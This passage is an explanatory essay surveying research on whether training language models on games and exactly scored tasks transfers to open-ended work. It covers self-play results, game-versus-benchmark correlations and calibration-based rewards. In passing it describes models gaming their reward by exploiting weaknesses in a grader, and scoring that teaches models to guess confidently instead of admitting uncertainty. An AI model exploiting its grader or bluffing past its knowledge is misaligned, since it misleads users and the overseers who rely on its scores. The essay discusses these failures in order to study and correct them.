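Self-play needs a correction for the advantage one seat has over the other. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest. The first seat then averages 0.2 and the second −0.2. The method subtracts each seat's average from its reward, so a win counts 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from the first seat and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 from the second. Without this correction, the model, which was rewarded only for winning, stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its move, and its score on general reasoning tests dropped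 from 44% to 40%.

Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of questions, six on mathematics and two on science and other academic subjects. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
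| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions, and they gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other two had already had that training and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Before game training, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. A model that does worse than random play is probably failing to give valid moves. Some of the large gains may therefore come from learning to follow a task's rules and reason to the end, which ordinary instruction training also teaches.

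Self-play did better than imitation for all five models, but imitation produced more than half of the gain for the two Qwen models. Training against a fixed opponent also worked less well than self-play. A model that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play, probably because it had learned the opponent's weaknesses.

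To find out what the trained model had learned from the games, Liu and colleagues had another language model look for three habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model split problems into cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which is reasonable because few mathematics problems call for it. These counts fit the idea that case analysis carried over from the games, but they don't rule out that the model was simply reasoning at greater length everywhere.

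Hu, Huo and colleagues objected that *SPIRAL*'s starting scores for the DeepSeek model were far below those DeepSeek had published, which would exaggerate any gain. The current version of *SPIRAL* reports starting scores of 90.8 and 53.0 on the two tests in question, against DeepSeek's 92.8 and 55.5, so the objection now matters little.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on two visual games. In Snake, the model received a board with two snakes and an apple and had to name the best and worst next moves. In the other game, it was given two pictures of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Each correct answer earned 1 point, with another 0.1 for correct formatting.

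After training on both tasks, the model's average score rose from 47.7 to 50.6 in visual mathematics, from 44.8 to 57.1 in geometry, and from 54.9 to 81.7 on arithmetic about scenes of simple 3D objects. It rose less, from 45.7 to 47.7, on college-level questions in six disciplines, including business and the humanities. The model's general visual ability hardly changed.

The controls support the claim that the scoring mattered. Training on Snake alone raised the average of the first three groups from 49.1 to 62.3. The average reached only 49.4 when randomly chosen moves were marked as correct. Imitating correct moves instead of learning by reward lowered the average to 47.2.

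Two details weaken the result for mathematics. The Snake prompts included hints written by GPT-4o, such as measuring the distance to the apple along the grid. Snake training raised the mathematics average by 1.7 points with these hints but only 0.3 without them, so the model may have learned some of its mathematics from the hints rather than the game. Xie and colleagues also report a lead of 28.7 points in geometry over MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics problems. But MM-Eureka scored 3.8 on one of the two geometry tests, where the model it was built from scored 45.6, and was slightly ahead on the other. The 3.8 looks more like the result of answers in a format the marking program couldn't read than of a loss of geometry skill.

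*Code2Logic* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025), since retitled *Game-RL*, made a more even comparison. The team wrote programs that generate questions about 30 games, such as where a Sokoban player will end up after a series of moves. Training on these questions raised four models' average scores on seven general visual tests by 1.0 to 2.3 points. The team then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the same way on different material. The copy trained on 5,000 game questions gained 2.37 points, while two others, each trained on 8,000 problems from a different geometry and mathematics collection, gained 1.59 and 1.92. The lead over the better collection is under half a point, so another run might reverse it, but the game questions were at least competitive with ordinary exercises.

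Training on a wider variety of games also helped. Tong and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 5,000 questions drawn from 4, 10 or 20 games. The version trained on 20 games improved most, both on games it had not seen and on the general tests. A model that practises one game can rely on tricks that work only in that game, and such tricks are less useful when it has to practise twenty.

### Training on mathematics, code or professional knowledge

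*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) examined models trained on checkable problems other than games. It compared 18 public models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests in mathematics, code and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables.

Scores rose by an average of 2.87 points on tests from the field a model had trained in and fell by an average of 3.19 points on other tests. Results varied widely, with 8 of the 18 models getting worse in their own field and 12 getting worse outside it. One coding model gained 30 points in its field and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model in the same series gained about 25 points in its field and 24 elsewhere. The median change outside the training field was a loss of about 2.5 points, so a few extreme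 cases don't explain the whole average drop.

Because public models differ in their data and training methods, Hu, Zhu and colleagues also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.13 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 1.81. Skill in mathematics did carry over to code, but neither mathematics nor code training helped with medicine, law and finance. The copy trained on professional knowledge improved at mathematics and got worse in its own field.

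Their explanation is that mathematics and code share a structure of definite steps, whereas legal or medical questions can require interpretation and the weighing of conflicting evidence. This fits the mismatch argument well, but some of the scores are too low to measure medical or legal reasoning. One finance model fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, where each answer is yes, no or maybe and guessing would get about a third right. Most of its responses must have failed for reasons other than poor medical reasoning, perhaps because the program could not extract an answer from them. A change in score could therefore reflect how often the model finishes in the expected form rather than how well it reasons about medicine.

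The result also depends on the starting model. Repeating the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised scores outside mathematics by 1.41 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Other researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on probability questions about cause and effect. Reinforcement learning carried over to new kinds of question better than imitation did, but only for some combinations of model size and training question, and the model needed some initial competence. Today's commercial models start out far more competent than a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the losses in *Breaking Barriers* are a poor estimate of how such training would affect them.

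### Every test had an answer key

Nearly all the transfer tests in these experiments have exact answers. The college-level questions in *Play to Generalize* cover art and design, but they are multiple-choice or short-answer, so nobody has to judge a design. The medical and legal tests in *Breaking Barriers* also use answer keys. Even the web shop, the test that looks most like an everyday errand, compares the purchase with a specification its designers wrote in advance.

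Both sides already expected some transfer between exactly scored tasks, so these experiments cannot settle whether training on games prepares a model for work that has no exact score. The losses in law and medicine do not settle it either, because answering a multiple-choice question about a contract is different from advising someone whether to sign one.

A direct experiment would start with four copies of a model that already follows instructions. One would get no further training. The other three would get equal amounts of training, one on games, one on mathematics and code, and one on open-ended work with people's ratings as the reward. Every copy would then write wedding speeches, plans for small firms and advice for headteachers. People who know each kind of work would compare pairs of pieces without knowing which copy wrote which.

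Suppose the game-trained copy would win 55% of comparisons with the untrained one in the long run. For an 80% chance of detecting this advantage at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

independent comparisons. At 20 minutes each, that is roughly 260 hours of expert time for one pair of copies. An advantage of 60% to 40% would take only 196 comparisons. Ten verdicts on the same speech don't count as ten independent comparisons, so the experiment would need many different tasks as well as many judges.

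The untrained copy should also get a prompt to think before it answers, because the *lmgame-Bench* results show how much a prompt can matter. Judges may prefer longer answers, and the training in *Play to Generalize* made responses longer, so the researchers would have to compare pieces of similar length. At least two judges should compare each pair. If Amina and Brian consistently want different things from a reading policy, averaging their votes would hide that a model had improved by one standard and worsened by the other.

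### A barrier or a higher price

Without that experiment, people have had to guess how far skill spreads from tasks that are easy to check. *A Bear Case*, an essay written before OpenAI released GPT-5, makes the pessimistic prediction that reinforcement learning on language models "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". It also predicts that workarounds, such as using a model's feedback as the reward, will bring at most a gain of fixed size. Neither prediction is based on a measured transfer rate.

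Others treat practice on a related task that is easier to check as equivalent to a smaller amount of practice on the task itself. If f(n) is how well a model does a task after practising n examples of it, then practising n examples of the related task would bring it to f(n/k), where k is a constant. If k is 5, for example, 50,000 olympiad mathematics problems would improve a model's judgement of which of two proofs is clearer as much as 10,000 direct comparisons of proofs. One participant in an online discussion guessed that k most likely lies between 3 and 10 for closely related tasks like these, but conceded that diminishing returns mean it isn't really constant.

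The two views predict different learning curves. If training on checkable problems always takes k times as many problems as direct practice, the curve shifts right by log k when n is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If there is a barrier to transfer, the curve levels off below what direct practice would achieve, however many checkable problems the model solves. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test several different amounts of training and have people judge the open-ended results each time. A single before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because a small gain could be the start of a slow rise or the last gain before the curve levels off.

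Hu, Zhu and colleagues measured progress during mathematics training. The gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere widened, then stabilised after the model had seen all its problems once. This is some evidence that the shortfall from training on a different kind of task is not constant, at least between mathematics and the other fields. But the later training repeated the same problems, the model was small, and the tests outside mathematics still had answer keys. Among exactly scored visual tasks, by contrast, *Code2Logic* found no disadvantage to training on games, since 5,000 game questions worked about as well as 8,000 geometry and mathematics problems.

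The way people accept or reject work can also make a difficulty that can be overcome look like a fixed limit. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that a researcher who discards every model-written experiment below a certain standard may see no progress even though each new model comes closer to meeting it. The essay's example is a coding task on which successive models improved long before their output would have looked useful.

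A simple calculation gives the same effect. Suppose the quality of a model's work is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the user accepts only work above 3. As the average rises from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5, the share of accepted work goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.3%, 6.7% and 15.9%. Someone who tried the first three models a few dozen times each could reasonably conclude that the models would never manage the task.

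There is also confusion about which tasks belong on which side. Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that a question can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. For example, a certain reaction either will or won't produce a certain substance, but a chemist has to run the experiment to find out. The outcome there is delayed, whereas in the sisters' dispute over furniture it is contested. A model might therefore transfer well to chemistry and badly to the furniture dispute, in which case a single value of k, or a single barrier, would describe neither.

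### What right-or-wrong scoring teaches about doubt

Training can also affect how a model responds when it lacks the answer. This matters for advice about uncertain work, where the most useful response may be that nobody can tell yet. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) that the usual way of scoring language models encourages guessing. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by answering, so guessing beats "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Even naming a random date for a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

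OpenAI's summary of the paper gives an example from a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts the older model first, although it made almost three times as many mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

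p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is zero when p = t, so answering pays only above the threshold. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
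| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

With a penalty of 1, the two OpenAI models above would average −0.51 and −0.04 points per question, so the newer one would score higher. The test is still scored exactly, so exact scoring is not what encourages guessing.

Some games penalize false confidence. In the Kuhn poker that Liu and colleagues used, a player who faces a bet can fold and lose 1 chip, or call and win or lose 2. If p is the player's chance of having the better card, calling is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 chips on average, so it beats folding only when p is above 25%. A good player has to estimate p and act on it, much as Kalai and colleagues want models to do. Chess has no equivalent, because a player can't decline to move. It is not known whether practice at folding makes a model more willing to say "I don't know" in other tasks, and this can't be determined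 from the reasoning tests in *SPIRAL* because they give no credit for declining to answer.

Linxin Song, Taiwei Shi and Jieyu Zhao found direct evidence of harm in "The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning" (2025). They tested models on math problems made unsolvable by missing information or ambiguous wording, where a good response would decline to give a number. In some cases, standard reinforcement learning on solvable problems cut the refusal rate by more than 80%. Every training problem had an answer, so a model that declined always lost the reward.

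Song and colleagues then made unanswerable problems 10% of the training material. This restored much of the lost caution with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems, and the improvement carried over to factual questions outside mathematics. But the researchers had built the unanswerable problems, so they knew when declining to answer was correct. Someone training an adviser would have to decide which of the headteacher's questions have no good answer, and competent advisers might disagree.

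Another remedy rewards a model for stating how sure it is. Mehul Damani, Isha Puri and colleagues describe one in "Beyond Binary Rewards" (2025), which they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to penalise misplaced confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

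p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected score's derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is q = p, which gives an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². A model that is 60% sure and says so has an expected score of 0.36. If it states 100% confidence instead, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect 0 by giving a deliberately absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding c prevents this, because p² is larger for an answer more likely to be right.

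Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The error was 0.37 after ordinary training, which scores answers only as right or wrong, and 0.03 after RLCR, with almost the same accuracy. In mathematics the figures were 0.26 and 0.10. On tests unlike the training questions, ordinary training made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it.

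This is good evidence that overconfidence comes from the choice of reward and that developers can reduce it. But the formula needs c, which records whether the answer was right. For a delayed outcome, c doesn't exist yet, and for a contested criterion, c may differ from person to person. A developer could use a judge's verdict instead, but the model would then learn to predict the judge's verdicts. The judge in the earlier example accepts 69% of reports, although only 60% meet the standard. A model perfectly calibrated to that judge would report 69% confidence on average, which is 9 points too high.

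### Training without an exact checker

If transfer from exact tasks is unreliable, developers can try to train on the harder work itself. Wei equates being able to check solutions with being able to build a training environment, so developers need something to replace the checker. One option is a learned verifier, a model that grades answers in place of fixed rules. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that fixed rules often fail even for questions with known answers. A rule that looks for "12 months" may reject "one year", and results could get worse as the researchers added more free-form training data from different fields.

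One experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model as the grader. It compared each response with a reference answer, and its estimated probability that the response was correct served as the reward. A second model of the same size, trained with these rewards, beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct by 8.6 percentage points. The gains extended to seven tests outside the training data. A learned verifier can reward a wider range of wording, but someone still has to supply a reference answer, and none exists for a task such as writing a couple's wedding speech.

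Verifier-free training needs a reference answer but no grader to compare the model's answer with it. In "Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers" (2025), Xiangxin Zhou, Zichen Liu and colleagues have the model write out its reasoning, then reward it with the probability that it would go on to produce the reference answer. If one line of reasoning makes the reference answer 60% likely and another makes it 20% likely, the first earns 0.6 and the second 0.2, and the model doesn't have to sample an answer. When only one wording counts as correct, this gives the same average reward as exact checking with less random variation. In tests on mathematics and on multiple-choice questions in science and other academic subjects, the method matched or beat training with a verifier.

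The method is weak on open-ended work because many different speeches could delight the same couple, and the probability of producing one particular speech is little evidence of how good the others are.

Rubric rewards come closer to tasks whose success cannot be judged with certainty. A rubric is a written list of weighted points for grading a response. In "Rubrics as Rewards" (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each training question in medicine and science, guided by expert reference answers. Another model graded each response against its rubric, and the grade became the reward. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the best model trained this way scored roughly 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a single overall mark from a judge.

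HealthBench uses rubrics that doctors wrote and a language model applies. The experiment therefore shows that training on rubrics improves performance on other people's rubrics. This is stronger evidence than a multiple-choice score, because the responses are full pieces of advice and doctors decided what mattered. But a response can satisfy every point in a rubric and still mislead a patient through its tone, if the rubric doesn't cover tone. Training would also push the model to exploit any weakness in the grader, for the same reasons that errors in the score U were dangerous.

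In "Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation" (2025), Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. They rewarded each plan according to how much it increased the probability of the chapter the novelist had actually written. A program can calculate this exactly, but it is only a proxy for a good story, since the novelist could have continued in many other ways. Readers who compared chapters in pairs preferred those from the trained model on almost every measure, most clearly for science fiction and fantasy. Because the model was trained on fiction, the experiment supports training directly on the real task but doesn't test whether a model could learn storytelling from games.

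## Correlations between game scores and other scores

In a correlation study, researchers give the same models a game test and some other test, then check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. The results help show whether a game score predicts how well a system will do other work. Because these studies involve no training, they can't show whether playing games taught the models anything.

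Researchers usually summarise the agreement between game scores and other scores as a correlation coefficient between −1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the pairs of scores fit a straight line. Spearman's uses only ranks, so it measures how similarly the two tests order the models.

A high coefficient can have a common cause, such as the general strength of the models. Let r_GA be the correlation between game scores and the quality of advice, and let r_GS and r_AS be the correlations of each with general strength. The correlation that remains among models of equal strength is

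(r_GA − r_GS × r_AS) / √((1 − r_GS²)(1 − r_AS²)).

If r_GA is 0.8 and the other two correlations are both 0.9, the result is (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05. The game score would then be no help in choosing between two equally strong advisers, even though r_GA is high.

### Toy games and real images

*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. It includes 1,000 program-generated questions about 18 puzzle games, such as folding a cube from a flat pattern, finding ships on a grid and tracking the seeds in mancala. It also includes 400 questions collected about real photographs, videos and maps. In one of these, the model must identify which video frames match the finished step in an IKEA instruction diagram. In others, it must count partly hidden objects or find a route across a transit network. Both sets cover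 fine-grained perception, spatial reasoning, constraint reasoning (finding an arrangement that fits several rules at once) and sequential planning.

Across the 25 models, the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the two sets were both 0.935. Among the 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the Pearson correlation was 0.960. It stayed between 0.928 and 0.966 when Liu and colleagues removed any one of the 11 sources of real-world questions. For the 164 real-world questions that were not single-choice, it was lower, at 0.86 or 0.77 depending on the weighting. Those questions also differ in subject from the rest, so the answer format may not explain the lower correlation.

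The real-world questions use real pictures, but they are scored as exactly as the games. Liu and colleagues removed every question with an ambiguous answer or too little visual evidence, a filter that would have excluded the headteacher's question about phonics. A program marks 350 of the remaining questions right or wrong. The other 50 ask for a plan of action and earn partial credit under fixed rules that compare its steps with a reference plan. The 0.935 correlation is therefore between two exactly scored tests.

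The team also tested whether seeing a solved game helps models answer the real questions. Four Qwen models answered the 400 questions again, this time seeing one randomly chosen puzzle and its final answer before each question. The table shows the average change in percentage points over three random pairings of puzzles and questions.

| Model | Perception | Spatial | Constraint | Planning | Overall |
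|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −3.3 | −2.0 | +5.7 | −10.3 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −13.3 | +2.0 | −4.4 | −0.3 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −2.3 | −13.7 | +15.6 | +6.3 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.7 | 0.0 | +2.7 | −3.3 | −0.3 |

Overall scores fell by an average of 1.3 points. Constraint reasoning improved for three models, but half of the constraint questions ask for a structured plan, and an example with a strictly formatted answer may have helped mainly with the format. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the change combines the game's content, its formatting and the extra text. A control group of solved examples not taken from games would have helped separate these.

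### How a wide range of models raises the correlation

The weakest of the 25 models scored 7.9% on the games and the strongest 73.9%. Suppose a model's real-world score is a straight-line function of its game score G with slope b, plus an unrelated error. Then

r² = b² var(G) / (b² var(G) + var(error)).

With r = 0.935, r² is 0.874, so the game score accounts for about seven times as much variance as the error (0.874/0.126). Among models with half the spread in game scores, the variance the game score accounts for falls to a quarter of what it was, while the error variance stays the same.

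| Standard deviation of game scores (points) | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 18 (all 25 models) | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.80 |
| 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 1.8 | 0.25 |

The games and the real-world questions are the same in every row. A study can report a higher correlation just by including some very weak models.

The published scores allow a rough check. These are the sequential-planning scores of the first seven models Liu and colleagues list, which also have the seven highest overall scores.

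| Model | Game score | Real score | Game rank | Real rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.4 | 68 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 75.2 | 73 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 70.8 | 61 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.0 | 72 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 51.5 | 67 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.6 | 63 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemma4-31B-it | 40.0 | 50 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

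The squared differences add up to 22. For n models without ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 minus 6 times this sum divided by n(n² − 1), so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 22)/(7 × 48) ≈ 0.61.

For all 25 models, the same calculation gives about 0.85.

With only seven models, the correlation of 0.61 is very uncertain. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 0.93, which includes both zero and the 0.85. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.8 raises the correlation to 0.77, and leaving out Gemma4-31B lowers it to 0.37. Each real planning score also comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so luck could easily have changed the order of the top six.

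The overall scores show the same pattern. The rank correlation is 0.935 for the whole group, but 0.71 for these seven models and 0.62 for the eleven that scored between 13% and 18% on the games. The straight-line model would predict a much lower correlation for the eleven because their game scores are so close together, but the relationship is curved. One extra point on the games went with about 1.8 extra points on the real-world questions among the eleven weaker models, but only about a quarter of a point among the top seven. Game scores are therefore still somewhat informative about similar models, but least so among the top models, which most buyers would want to compare. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 15 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the games but 2 points lower on the real-world questions.

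Across all 25 models, scores on the planning games have a rank correlation of 0.85 with real-world planning, 0.85 with spatial reasoning, 0.80 with perception and 0.75 with constraint reasoning. If the games measured planning in particular, their correlation with real-world planning should be the highest, but the correlation with spatial reasoning is equally high. The two halves of the benchmark therefore appear to share mostly a general ability to answer questions about images. That ability probably depends partly on how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 69.8% on the whole benchmark with reasoning on and 28.3% with it off.

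### Which games go with mathematics, coding or language

*lmgame-Bench*, whose training experiments on Sokoban and Tetris appeared earlier, also compares how models rank on its games and on 20 public benchmarks. The comparison covers eight models, including o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sokoban ranks correlated strongly with ranks in mathematics and coding. Ranks in Tetris and the number puzzle 2048 correlated with those on pattern puzzles, and ranks in the matching game Candy Crush correlated with those in coding. Ranks in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony, correlated with those on a language test.

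These pairings are plausible, but five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations. About five of those would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. With only eight models, a correlation has to be large to pass, so even those that pass by chance look impressive.

The team then predicted each game's ranking as a weighted sum of the models' ranks in five categories. They did not allow negative weights, since being worse at mathematics should not make a model better at Tetris. The first set of categories was language, physics, visual understanding, mathematics and coding, and the second replaced language and physics with factual knowledge and puzzles. "Fit" is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

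| Game | Largest weights, first set | Fit | Largest weights, second set | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | coding 2.2, mathematics 2.2 | 0.93 | puzzles 2.4, mathematics 1.7 | 0.98 |
| Tetris | coding 2.2, mathematics 2.0 | 0.83 | puzzles 6.6, visual 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Ace Attorney | language 3.4, mathematics 2.4 | 0.85 | puzzles 4.9, knowledge 1.6 | 0.85 |
| Candy Crush | physics 3.4, coding 2.5 | 0.86 | puzzles 3.3, knowledge 2.2 | 0.91 |
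| 2048 | mathematics 1.9, physics 0.3 | 0.25 | puzzles 5.0 | 0.73 |
| Super Mario Bros | physics 1.9, mathematics 0.6 | 0.30 | mathematics 1.3, coding 0.7 | 0.22 |

*lmgame-Bench* concludes from the first set that mathematics and coding drive performance at Sokoban, Tetris and 2048. But for 2048, the weight on coding is zero and the fit is poor. For Tetris, the weight on mathematics falls from 2.0 to almost nothing when puzzles are included as a category. The categories overlap so much that the weights depend on which ones the researchers included.

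The good fits are also weaker evidence than they seem. An ordinary regression with five predictors and a constant, fitted to eight models, explains on average 5/7 of the variance, a fit of about 0.85, even if the predictors are random numbers. Banning negative weights reduces this effect, but a fit of 0.83 or 0.86 could still be mostly due to chance.

The data may also contain errors, because some labels in the published table of ranks are probably wrong. The table, headed "1 = best", puts GPT-4o first on all four mathematics tests, ahead of o3, a model trained for long reasoning. Reversing the order would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of o3 on two of the tests, which is hardly more believable. If the mistake is only in the printed table, the results are unaffected.

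Memorised text can also produce a correlation. *lmgame-Bench* found that models did better at Ace Attorney when their output resembled fan transcripts posted online. After it changed the names, reworded the text and required explicit reasoning, that link disappeared, and the ranking followed the judged quality of the models' reasoning instead. Without these changes, the game would have partly measured memorisation, even though it appeared to measure deduction.

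*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) earlier compared interactive games with tests of particular cognitive abilities and also found large differences within a single game. Correlations between scores on the game Private/Shared and 12 ability tests ranged from −0.04 to 0.98. Even if many of these figures are imprecise, the claim that "games predict other abilities" is too broad to test, because the correlation depends on the game and the ability.

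### Success at one game and failure at the next

In a 2026 paper, Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues doubt that success at one game predicts success even at another. According to *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary from the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon, they argue that AI's famous victories came from systems tuned to a single game. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can fail if the screen's colours change or objects move slightly. Programs that search future moves are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models often depend on software built for each game, which reads the screen and keeps notes for them.

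*lmgame-Bench* gives evidence that added software affects game scores. With its tools for reading the board and remembering past moves, 86.7% of runs did better than random play, compared with 60% without them.

Togelius and colleagues also compare learning times. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, a curiosity-driven learning system may need four million keyboard actions to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while a person usually works out even unfamiliar mechanics in under 10 hours. The researchers propose a much harder test, in which a system would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store after only as much practice as a person would need. They expect "almost certain failure" from a language model facing a game it has not seen.

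*AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) criticised the Arcade Learning Environment, the collection of Atari games that DeepMind used, because researchers could tune a system to games they knew in advance. The paper called this problem game specificity. Togelius and others have since built *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models intended to avoid it. The benchmark describes games in a compact language so that researchers can keep producing new ones.

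A model's score on one game can be a poor predictor of its score on a closely related one. Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), in which models had to work out the state of a game after seven steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro was completely right in 65% of cases for ordinary checkers, 5% for a small version and none for a tiny version. In the game Battlebrushes, it was right 30% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper model in the same series, was right every time. However, predicting states is only part of playing well, and both models are now old.

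Later results have made the prediction of almost certain failure out of date. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in March 2026 to more than 60% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Popular Science also mentions SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind system that can play some 3D games it was not trained on, though Togelius and colleagues consider such systems still well short of human players. Neither result meets their proposed test of 100 commercial games with no more practice than a human would get.

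Current models can still be weak at simple games that they have certainly read about. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) had three frontier models play Connect Four. The models won every game against an opponent that moved at random. Each model also played 10 games against an imperfect search program and won none, losing after an average of 10.3 of its own moves. With perfect play by both sides, the game lasts 41 moves, counting both players' moves.

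Poor play of this kind doesn't contradict the 0.935 correlation in *Game2Real-Bench*. A correlation compares models with one another, so a model can come first on both tests and still fail half the questions on each. Togelius and colleagues suggest that a system unable to handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world. They also point out that the same language models are excellent programmers, and explain this by treating programming as a game with clear rules and quick feedback on which the models have trained heavily. That explanation fits the record well, but it means that failure at an unfamiliar game is a poor predictor of failure at a familiar job. Their evidence can't show whether advising a headteacher is more like the game or the job.

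### A study with an uncertain outcome

These studies mostly compared game scores with scores that come from a rule or an answer key. One exception, among the 20 benchmarks in *lmgame-Bench*, is Chatbot Arena (Vision), which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. But the correlations use only these ranks and don't account for error in the votes. To find out whether game scores predict success at work where the criterion for success is unclear or contested, researchers would have to measure that success with judges who can be wrong, and report the judges' error.

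The judges' error matters because it lowers the correlation. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(game reliability × outcome reliability).

Suppose the true correlation between game skill and the quality of advice is 0.6, the game scores have a reliability of 0.9, and a single judge's verdicts on the advice have a reliability of 0.3. A study would then find a correlation of 0.6 × √0.27, or about 0.31. A reader who did not know the judge's reliability could easily conclude that game skill has little relation to the quality of advice. Averaging the verdicts of five equally reliable, independent judges would raise their reliability to (5 × 0.3)/(1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.68 and the observed correlation to 0.47.

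This correction works only if the judges' errors are random. If the judges share a preference for long answers, and the models that think longest also write longer answers and win more games, that preference will raise the correlation. As in the training experiment proposed earlier, researchers would have to compare answers of similar length and report results separately for each contested standard.

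The study would need about 47 models of similar general strength to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 at the 5% level, even if the scores contained no error. The models should also come from different developers. Nine of the 25 models in *Game2Real-Bench* belong to the Qwen family and probably share much of their training, so they count as fewer than nine independent observations.

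## The same work scored by tests and by experts

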